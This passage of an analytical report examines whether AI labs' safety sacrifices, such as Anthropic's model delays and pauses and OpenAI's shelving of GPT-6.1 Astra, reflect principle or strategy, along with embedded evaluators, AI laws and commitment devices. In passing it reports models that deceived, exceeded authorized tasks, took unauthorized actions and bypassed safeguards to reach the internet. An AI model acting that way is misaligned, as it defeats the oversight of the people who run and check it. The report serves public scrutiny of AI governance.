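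This explanation is plausible, but Eldar and Ørberg offer no evidence that either company's board reasoned this way. OpenAI's foundation appoints its whole board and could have resisted the deal. The two chief executives may have judged the risks differently, or OpenAI may have believed that its contract protected the same limits.

### Four months without a public Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them in the meantime, while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

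In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Counting from February, this rival took about eight months to come close, and Anthropic had kept the models off the open market for half that time.

The delay probably hurt Anthropic's lead more than its sales. The company was short of chips that spring, and running a large new model would have left fewer for the models it was already selling. The delay also gave the partners time to repair their systems, and so a reason to value Anthropic as a supplier.

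If Anthropic hoped for goodwill in Washington, it didn't get it. The Next Web reports that the White House intervened after the release. The government blocked Fable 5, one of Anthropic's public models, in what *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion". But this outcome doesn't show that Anthropic expected nothing in return.

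Another reason the Mythos delay is a weaker test than the Pentagon dispute is that by February the RSP left most such delays to Anthropic's judgment. The company was making a new decision more than keeping a promise.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI released a later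 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI therefore went without its planned flagship for some weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Companies give such models access to their files and accounts, and after the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. A lab that cared only about sales could therefore also have shelved this model. The decision would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's principles if its customers had wanted the model and only outsiders had been at risk.

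### What Anthropic paused in November

Amodei announced several restrictions on 30 November 2026. Some headlines ran them together, but they differ in scope:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.
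- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He gave no end date.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
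- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei wants a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks that summer, after two incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay. The delay is therefore a better test of principle, because the company was under less immediate pressure to act. He was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including senior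 leaders from the teams that build the models.

Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers come to roughly $4 billion for six weeks, but most of that money was not wasted because only pretraining stopped. If customers were waiting for capacity, the delay may even have temporarily eased Anthropic's chip shortage.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes, raised a similar doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the six weeks on later stages of training, as it normally would. Another commenter, Jacob Young, would expect a whistleblower to expose such a deception. Anthropic could answer the doubt by publishing the training schedule it had before it decided to pause.

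The lost time was more serious. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay put half of that lead at risk. But OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, had already lost time to its own delay in September, so Anthropic's net loss was probably smaller.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei said only that Anthropic had decided "recently". If it decided before the listing, it put the share sale at some risk, but if it decided afterwards, it had already received the money.

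Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher at $106.45 after news of the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). With about 17 billion shares, the rise added nearly $250 billion to the company's value in a day. Investors may have been buying for another reason, though, since Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

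Anthropic also needed public support. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Voters had turned against the industry in November's elections, and a new Congress was due to take office in January. A visible act of restraint could help with employees, legislators and the public, so it is hard to tell what Anthropic wanted from it.

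### Google DeepMind and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta is publicly known to have made a sacrifice of this size. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. Meta cited safety when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, but it was also about to sell access to that model.

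Google and Meta had more money of their own than Anthropic or OpenAI, so if labs kept costly promises whenever they could afford to, these two should have supplied the most examples. Their absence fits the idea that labs make sacrifices to gain something they lack, since a company with a large existing business depends less on a reputation for safety. It also fits the simpler idea that Anthropic's leaders care more about safety. And a company that quietly cancels a dangerous project leaves no public record, so Google and Meta may have made some sacrifices that outsiders never saw.

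### Two lists of Anthropic's conduct

In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked, Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine of its actions from the past year that looked like those of a company racing to win. Amodei answered on 21 October with nine others that he considered good for safety and commercially costly.

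Four of Calvin's items concerned speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker rules. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on the models it uses internally. The other three were the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down Claude's break-ins, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

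Amodei's list included the Mythos delay, the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. It also included biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He called Calvin's four items about speed ordinary business. He said the weaker rules were necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the last three better.

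Comparing the two lists of nine items settles nothing, because each man chose examples that helped his case. The items also can't be measured in the same unit. Anthropic's gift of shares to its public benefit fund was worth tens of billions of dollars, while the detailed safety reports on Amodei's list required mostly staff time. A fairer method would have been to list every public commitment Anthropic had in October 2025 and check each one a year later.

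Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the nine things on his list, Anthropic's own employees would have condemned it, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). This suggests a check in which an investigator removes the companies' names from a set of decisions and asks several people to judge whether each one was a sacrifice. If the judgments change when the names are restored, they depend more on the company's reputation than on what it did.

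Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Mowshowitz doubts that any of them was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, including some the public can't see. Harsher critics think the whole record is strategic. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls being a responsible AI company "a market position, not a moral one", and a commentary from Fudan University treats Anthropic's talk of a pause as part of a long-term strategy that also includes defence work and cybersecurity.

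Amodei's defence makes the two motives even harder to separate. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but his "race to the top" also relies on "market-like forces" to reward such choices. Competitors would have little reason to copy a sacrifice that earned nothing. A reward therefore doesn't show that the principle was fake, because Anthropic might have made the same choice without one.

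### When every sacrifice counts as a purchase

The scarcity claim rules nothing out if its supporters can answer each of these cases by naming something the lab gained. They could say that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to please its researchers, delayed Mythos to win the trust of companies worried about hackers, and paused in November to please the new Congress. If Anthropic had done the opposite each time, they could have said that it needed revenue. Popper criticized Adler's psychology for the same reason.

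This defence also reduces the support the scarcity claim could have gained if Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon. Before the dispute, a supporter of the claim might have put the chance of a refusal at only 10%, while someone who believed in Anthropic's principles might have put it at 80%. The refusal was then eight times as likely under the second view, which is strong evidence against the first. If the supporter of scarcity instead allows that Anthropic might refuse in order to win loyalty, and raises the chance to 50%, the refusal is only 1.6 times as likely under the rival view. But giving in would then have been only 2.5 times as likely under the scarcity claim as under the rival view, down from 4.5 times.

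The original claim is stricter than this defence. It holds that commitments favour the resource a lab lacks most, so finding some benefit is not enough. Let $\lambda_i$ be the shadow price of resource $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the amount of it that a sacrifice adds to the lab's supply, which is negative for whatever the lab gives up. For small changes, the claim allows a sacrifice only if

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta_i > 0.$$

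In the earlier example, each project needs 2 units of compute and 1 team. Suppose the lab can give up 10 units of compute for a safety measure that would attract 5 more teams. With 200 units and 80 teams, it has compute to spare, and the measure raises its output from 80 projects to 85. With 100 units and 80 teams, the same measure lowers its output from 50 projects to 45, because the lab has less compute and the new teams have nothing to work on. According to the scarcity claim, the lab could make this sacrifice only in the first case, even though it would gain 5 teams in both.

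So an investigator who establishes the shadow prices first can refute the claim. But nobody can measure them well for real labs. The value of customers' trust and public support is especially hard to measure, and neither was on the original list of resources.

### Predictions to write down first

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what a lab does when a sacrifice stops paying.

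| What happens | If the lab was buying a resource | If it was acting on principle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside will learn of the sacrifice | The lab rarely makes it | The lab makes it about as often as a public one |
| The expected reward does not appear | The lab relaxes the limit | The limit stays |
| Rivals adopt the same limit, so it no longer wins staff or customers from them | The lab loses interest, unless dropping it would drive them away | The limit stays |
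| A different resource becomes the scarcest | The lab makes sacrifices that please the new holder | The lab keeps the old limit even if it costs more |

Outsiders may soon be able to count how often Anthropic delayed or restricted a model without announcing it, because the company has given METR and other evaluators employee-like access. Amodei revealed only in October that Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February, according to 新智元. A company trying to improve its reputation might have publicized such a long delay sooner, but he disclosed it when critics were attacking Anthropic's reputation.

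The best test of the two explanations for the Pentagon dispute would be a new offer from the department to restore the contract and remove the label if Anthropic dropped its two exceptions. The offer would have to come when the company was losing customers and none of its researchers were threatening to leave. The purchase explanation predicts that Anthropic would accept, and the principle explanation predicts that it would refuse again.

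The November delay offers a test of the purchase explanation within weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in the summer each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal work. Amodei announced no comparable criteria for resuming pretraining in January, only that the company had to be satisfied. If Anthropic published such criteria now, its evaluators could check whether it met them. If it resumed on time despite a serious shortfall in its safeguards, that would favour the purchase explanation, especially if public attention had moved on. A longer delay would be hard to explain as a purchase if OpenAI and Google kept training, customers were asking for the model and no new law was in prospect. If the safeguards are ready on time, Anthropic would resume under either explanation, so the result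 would not distinguish between them.

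## What makes a commitment last

Anthropic's motives would matter less if the company could not easily break its promises. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check what a company believes, and nobody could force it to stop, so this promise depends entirely on the people who made it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a promise persuades others only if breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. One of his examples was a company's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders could not take it to court if it failed to repay.

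*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a sincere commitment can fail even if the aims behind it never change. A government that wants to keep people off a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this build despite the announcement. A lab's promise to pause has the same weakness. The promise attracts careful researchers while the pause is still far off, but by the time the pause falls due, they have already joined and the lab has only the drawbacks of pausing left to consider.

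*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, explains why someone powerful might accept limits. English kings had forced subjects to lend them money and then repaid it late. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms, and people became more willing to lend. Government debt grew from about £1 million to about £17 million in nine years, and interest rates later fell. Historians dispute how much the new constitution contributed to these changes. But if North and Weingast are right, a lab that can't change its promises without others' consent should get scarce resources on better terms from people who care about those promises.

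### When breaking a promise pays

Let $q$ be the amount of a scarce resource that a promise uses up and $\lambda$ the shadow price of that resource in dollars. Let $d$ be the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and $F$ what the lab would then lose in fines, staff and customers. A lab that cares only about money keeps the promise as long as

$$\lambda q \le dF.$$

Suppose a lab has promised to reserve 2,000 chips for safety research and would lose $100 million if outsiders caught it using them for something else.

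| Value of one more chip for a year | Gain from breaking the promise | If discovery is as likely as not | If discovery is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The lab keeps it | The lab keeps it |
| $10,000 | $20 million | The lab keeps it | The lab keeps it |
| $40,000 | $80 million | The lab breaks it | The lab keeps it |
| $100,000 | $200 million | The lab breaks it | The lab breaks it |

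If the lab has a 50% chance of being caught, it breaks its commitment once a chip is worth more than $25,000 a year. That threshold doubles to $50,000 if the lab is certain to be caught. A severe enough shortage can still make breaking the commitment worth any fixed penalty, so a penalty that grows with the lab, such as a percentage of its revenue, should work for longer.

The lab can also revise the promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and lose only the trust of those who relied on it. A commitment will last only if the lab would lose a lot by either breaking or revising it.

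### Five ways for a lab to bind itself

| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The lab alone | Nobody, unless a law or contract covers it | The lab rewrites it when it becomes expensive |
| Charter provision | The directors and stockholders together | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The owners agree to drop it, or courts defer to the directors |
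| Trust that elects directors | Whoever its terms allow, such as a supermajority of stockholders | Whoever its terms name | The trustees choose compliant directors, and nobody entitled to sue has a reason to |
| Contract with an outside evaluator | The lab and the evaluator | Either of them | The lab narrows the access, removes evidence from the report or lets the contract end |
| Law | The legislature | Usually a public official | The duties are weak, the fines are small or the official does nothing |

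A lab can strengthen a policy it still controls. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Anthropic already has an outsider check each year whether it followed its main procedures. But a strict policy can make a lab less candid. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Partly for this reason, GovAI preferred an open revision to a promise the company would not follow. But it also feared that other labs would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

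A charter protects a commitment less than it seems to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Delaware courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. This rule protects the directors of a public benefit corporation almost as well when they put profit first as when they put safety first.

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court. A trust set up to serve a purpose rather than particular people, such as Anthropic's, has no beneficiaries, so its founder has to name someone who can sue the trustees. A charity is in a better position because the state's attorney general can act for the public, which gave California and Delaware their leverage over OpenAI.

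### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The two companies then signed quite different agreements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research published its conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

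| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, and selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
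| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI's assessors also publish their own reports, although OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will see findings that the public can't. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access.

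Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

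Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers wouldn't know whether the missing information concerned a danger or a trade secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and METR because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work, since it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and has more freedom because it sets its own priorities within that run.

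METR published its first results on Anthropic under the new arrangement on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted Anthropic's judgment that its models had not crossed a warning threshold. An outsider could not have made that argument from Anthropic's public figures alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

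Liam Byrne's British parliamentary committee asked to see the full version of METR's report, and Anthropic declined. Byrne's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee could keep trade secrets from competitors, so a second refusal would be harder to justify than the first.

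Even a fully informed evaluator may have little to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that labs rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If she is right, readers need to see the evidence, because experts can't yet develop standards from one another's private judgments. Anthropic's removals are therefore more damaging than similar removals would be in financial auditing, where accountants already agree on methods.

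In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the labs, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. METR's November reports, which came out after the essay, were more independent than Gyges expected, but they don't refute the point about revocation.

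Anthropic is also paying to create more evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture would bring far more staff than METR, but it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has its own interest in new releases.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, a detailed report at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. A six-week visit is too short for the first two. Evaluators raise $d$, the chance of discovery in the worked example, but they can't impose a fine, so the penalty still has to come from employees, customers, investors or a government.

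### What the law adds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, protects model weights and handles dangers from its internal use of models. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger.

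SB 53 makes it illegal for a lab to ignore its framework, but the lab may still weaken it. If the lab makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but creates a state office to oversee companies and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

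The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must state in advance which risks it will accept, and may proceed with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. It must send its framework, and any later changes, to the EU's AI Office unredacted. The company can still weaken the framework, but a regulator can then decide that it no longer satisfies the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

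The maximum fines differ enormously:

- California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
- New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- The European Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. It is the only one of the three maximums that rises with a lab's revenue. But $1.5 billion is far less than the nearly $9 billion Anthropic would have wasted by leaving its machines idle for three months in autumn 2026. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market may therefore deter a lab more than the fine.

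Officials have had little time to enforce these rules, since the Commission's power to fine developers of such models began only on 2 August 2026. In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could ask for an investigation but couldn't bring a case itself.

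That dispute gives other labs a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that each commitment instead state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. SB 53 largely lets the labs decide how precise to be. GovAI notes that Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its wider promises by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP. This lets Anthropic promise more in the RSP than it is willing to have a court enforce, but it also gives the RSP less legal protection.

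### Making betrayal expensive for the owners

A lab can also tie pay to its safety commitments, so that employees lose money if it breaks them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers share awards whose size depends on the lab's safety record. Suppose a researcher will receive 1,500 shares if the lab meets its safety goals and 500 if it doesn't. At $100 a share, the researcher loses $100,000 if the lab misses its goals. If these are the researcher's only shares, the researcher would gain from the lab dropping the goals only if doing so more than tripled the share price.

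The incentive is much weaker for someone who already owns many shares. If the same researcher also owns 10,000 ordinary shares, a rise of about 10% makes up for the smaller award. Long-serving employees, who often have the most influence, are therefore the hardest to motivate this way.

The chapter's other proposals are two unusual kinds of debt:

- A corporate social responsibility bond doesn't have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals.
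- "Flexible low yield paper" is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

A lab could raise cash through either a social responsibility bond or convertible debt, and use it to pay researchers and suppliers who would otherwise demand shares. Both also make the existing owners lose money if the lab breaks its promise. With a $1 billion social responsibility bond, they lose $1 billion whatever the company is worth. With $1 billion of debt that converts into 10% of the company if the promise is broken, the loss depends on the company's value. If the company is worth $20 billion, the owners give up $2 billion in shares but no longer owe $1 billion, so they lose $1 billion. If it is worth $500 billion, they lose $49 billion. The convertible debt is therefore better suited to a lab that expects to grow, because the penalty grows with the company's value.

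These investors would also have a reason to sue, which Anthropic's stockholders mostly lack, because a bondholder who could prove that the lab had broken its promise would be paid. But because of that payment, an investor might buy the convertible debt hoping that the lab would abandon its mission, and then encourage it to do so.

Few people may want to buy either security. Someone who buys the social responsibility bond gets nothing back if all goes well, so the purchase is close to a donation. The convertible debt pays a low return unless the mission fails. According to the chapter, a private company can't offer such securities to the general public and has to find wealthy people or institutions willing to accept less money for a social purpose. OpenAI's early history suggests that such buyers are rare. Its non-profit had received about $135 million in donations by 2024, while Anthropic's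 share sale raised about 600 times as much. Now that Anthropic is listed, it could offer mission-protecting bonds to ordinary savers, but they would need to trust whoever decides whether it has kept its mission.

### How to judge a commitment

An outsider can estimate how long a commitment will last by asking four questions:

1. Which resource holder wants the lab to keep it, and does the lab still need that holder?
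2. What would it cost the lab if researchers, money, chips, users or government goodwill ran short?
3. Who can revise it, and how quickly?
4. Who would notice a breach, and what could they do about it?

DeepSeek's policy of releasing its models' weights pleases developers and, by its founder's account, its own engineers. The policy costs DeepSeek little revenue while it lacks the chips to serve all its customers, but will cost more if it gets enough chips and its new investors want more income. DeepSeek can change the policy on its own. If it withheld a new model's weights, everyone would notice immediately but could do little except use another model. The policy will probably last as long as the chip shortage, unless the company's new safety reviews or the Chinese government stop a release first.

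OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Two attorneys general wanted this rule, and OpenAI can't drop it without reopening its agreement with them. The rule is easy to follow while investors are eager, but it could mean giving up badly needed revenue if OpenAI ran short of money and had a profitable, dangerous product ready to sell. A breach would be very hard to notice, because directors who were thinking about revenue could record only their safety reasons. OpenAI would therefore probably keep the rule during a shortage of capital, but its directors might stop following it.

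Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one appeals to its safety staff and to legislators. Anthropic loses the most research time when the new model is most powerful, which is also when the wait matters most. It would lose 1.4 days of work if the model sped up research by 10%, and 14 days if the model doubled the speed. The commitment would be easier to keep if a law imposed the same wait on rivals. Until then, METR's team may be able to see whether Anthropic starts early, but Anthropic can shorten the wait at any time, and METR can only report the change.
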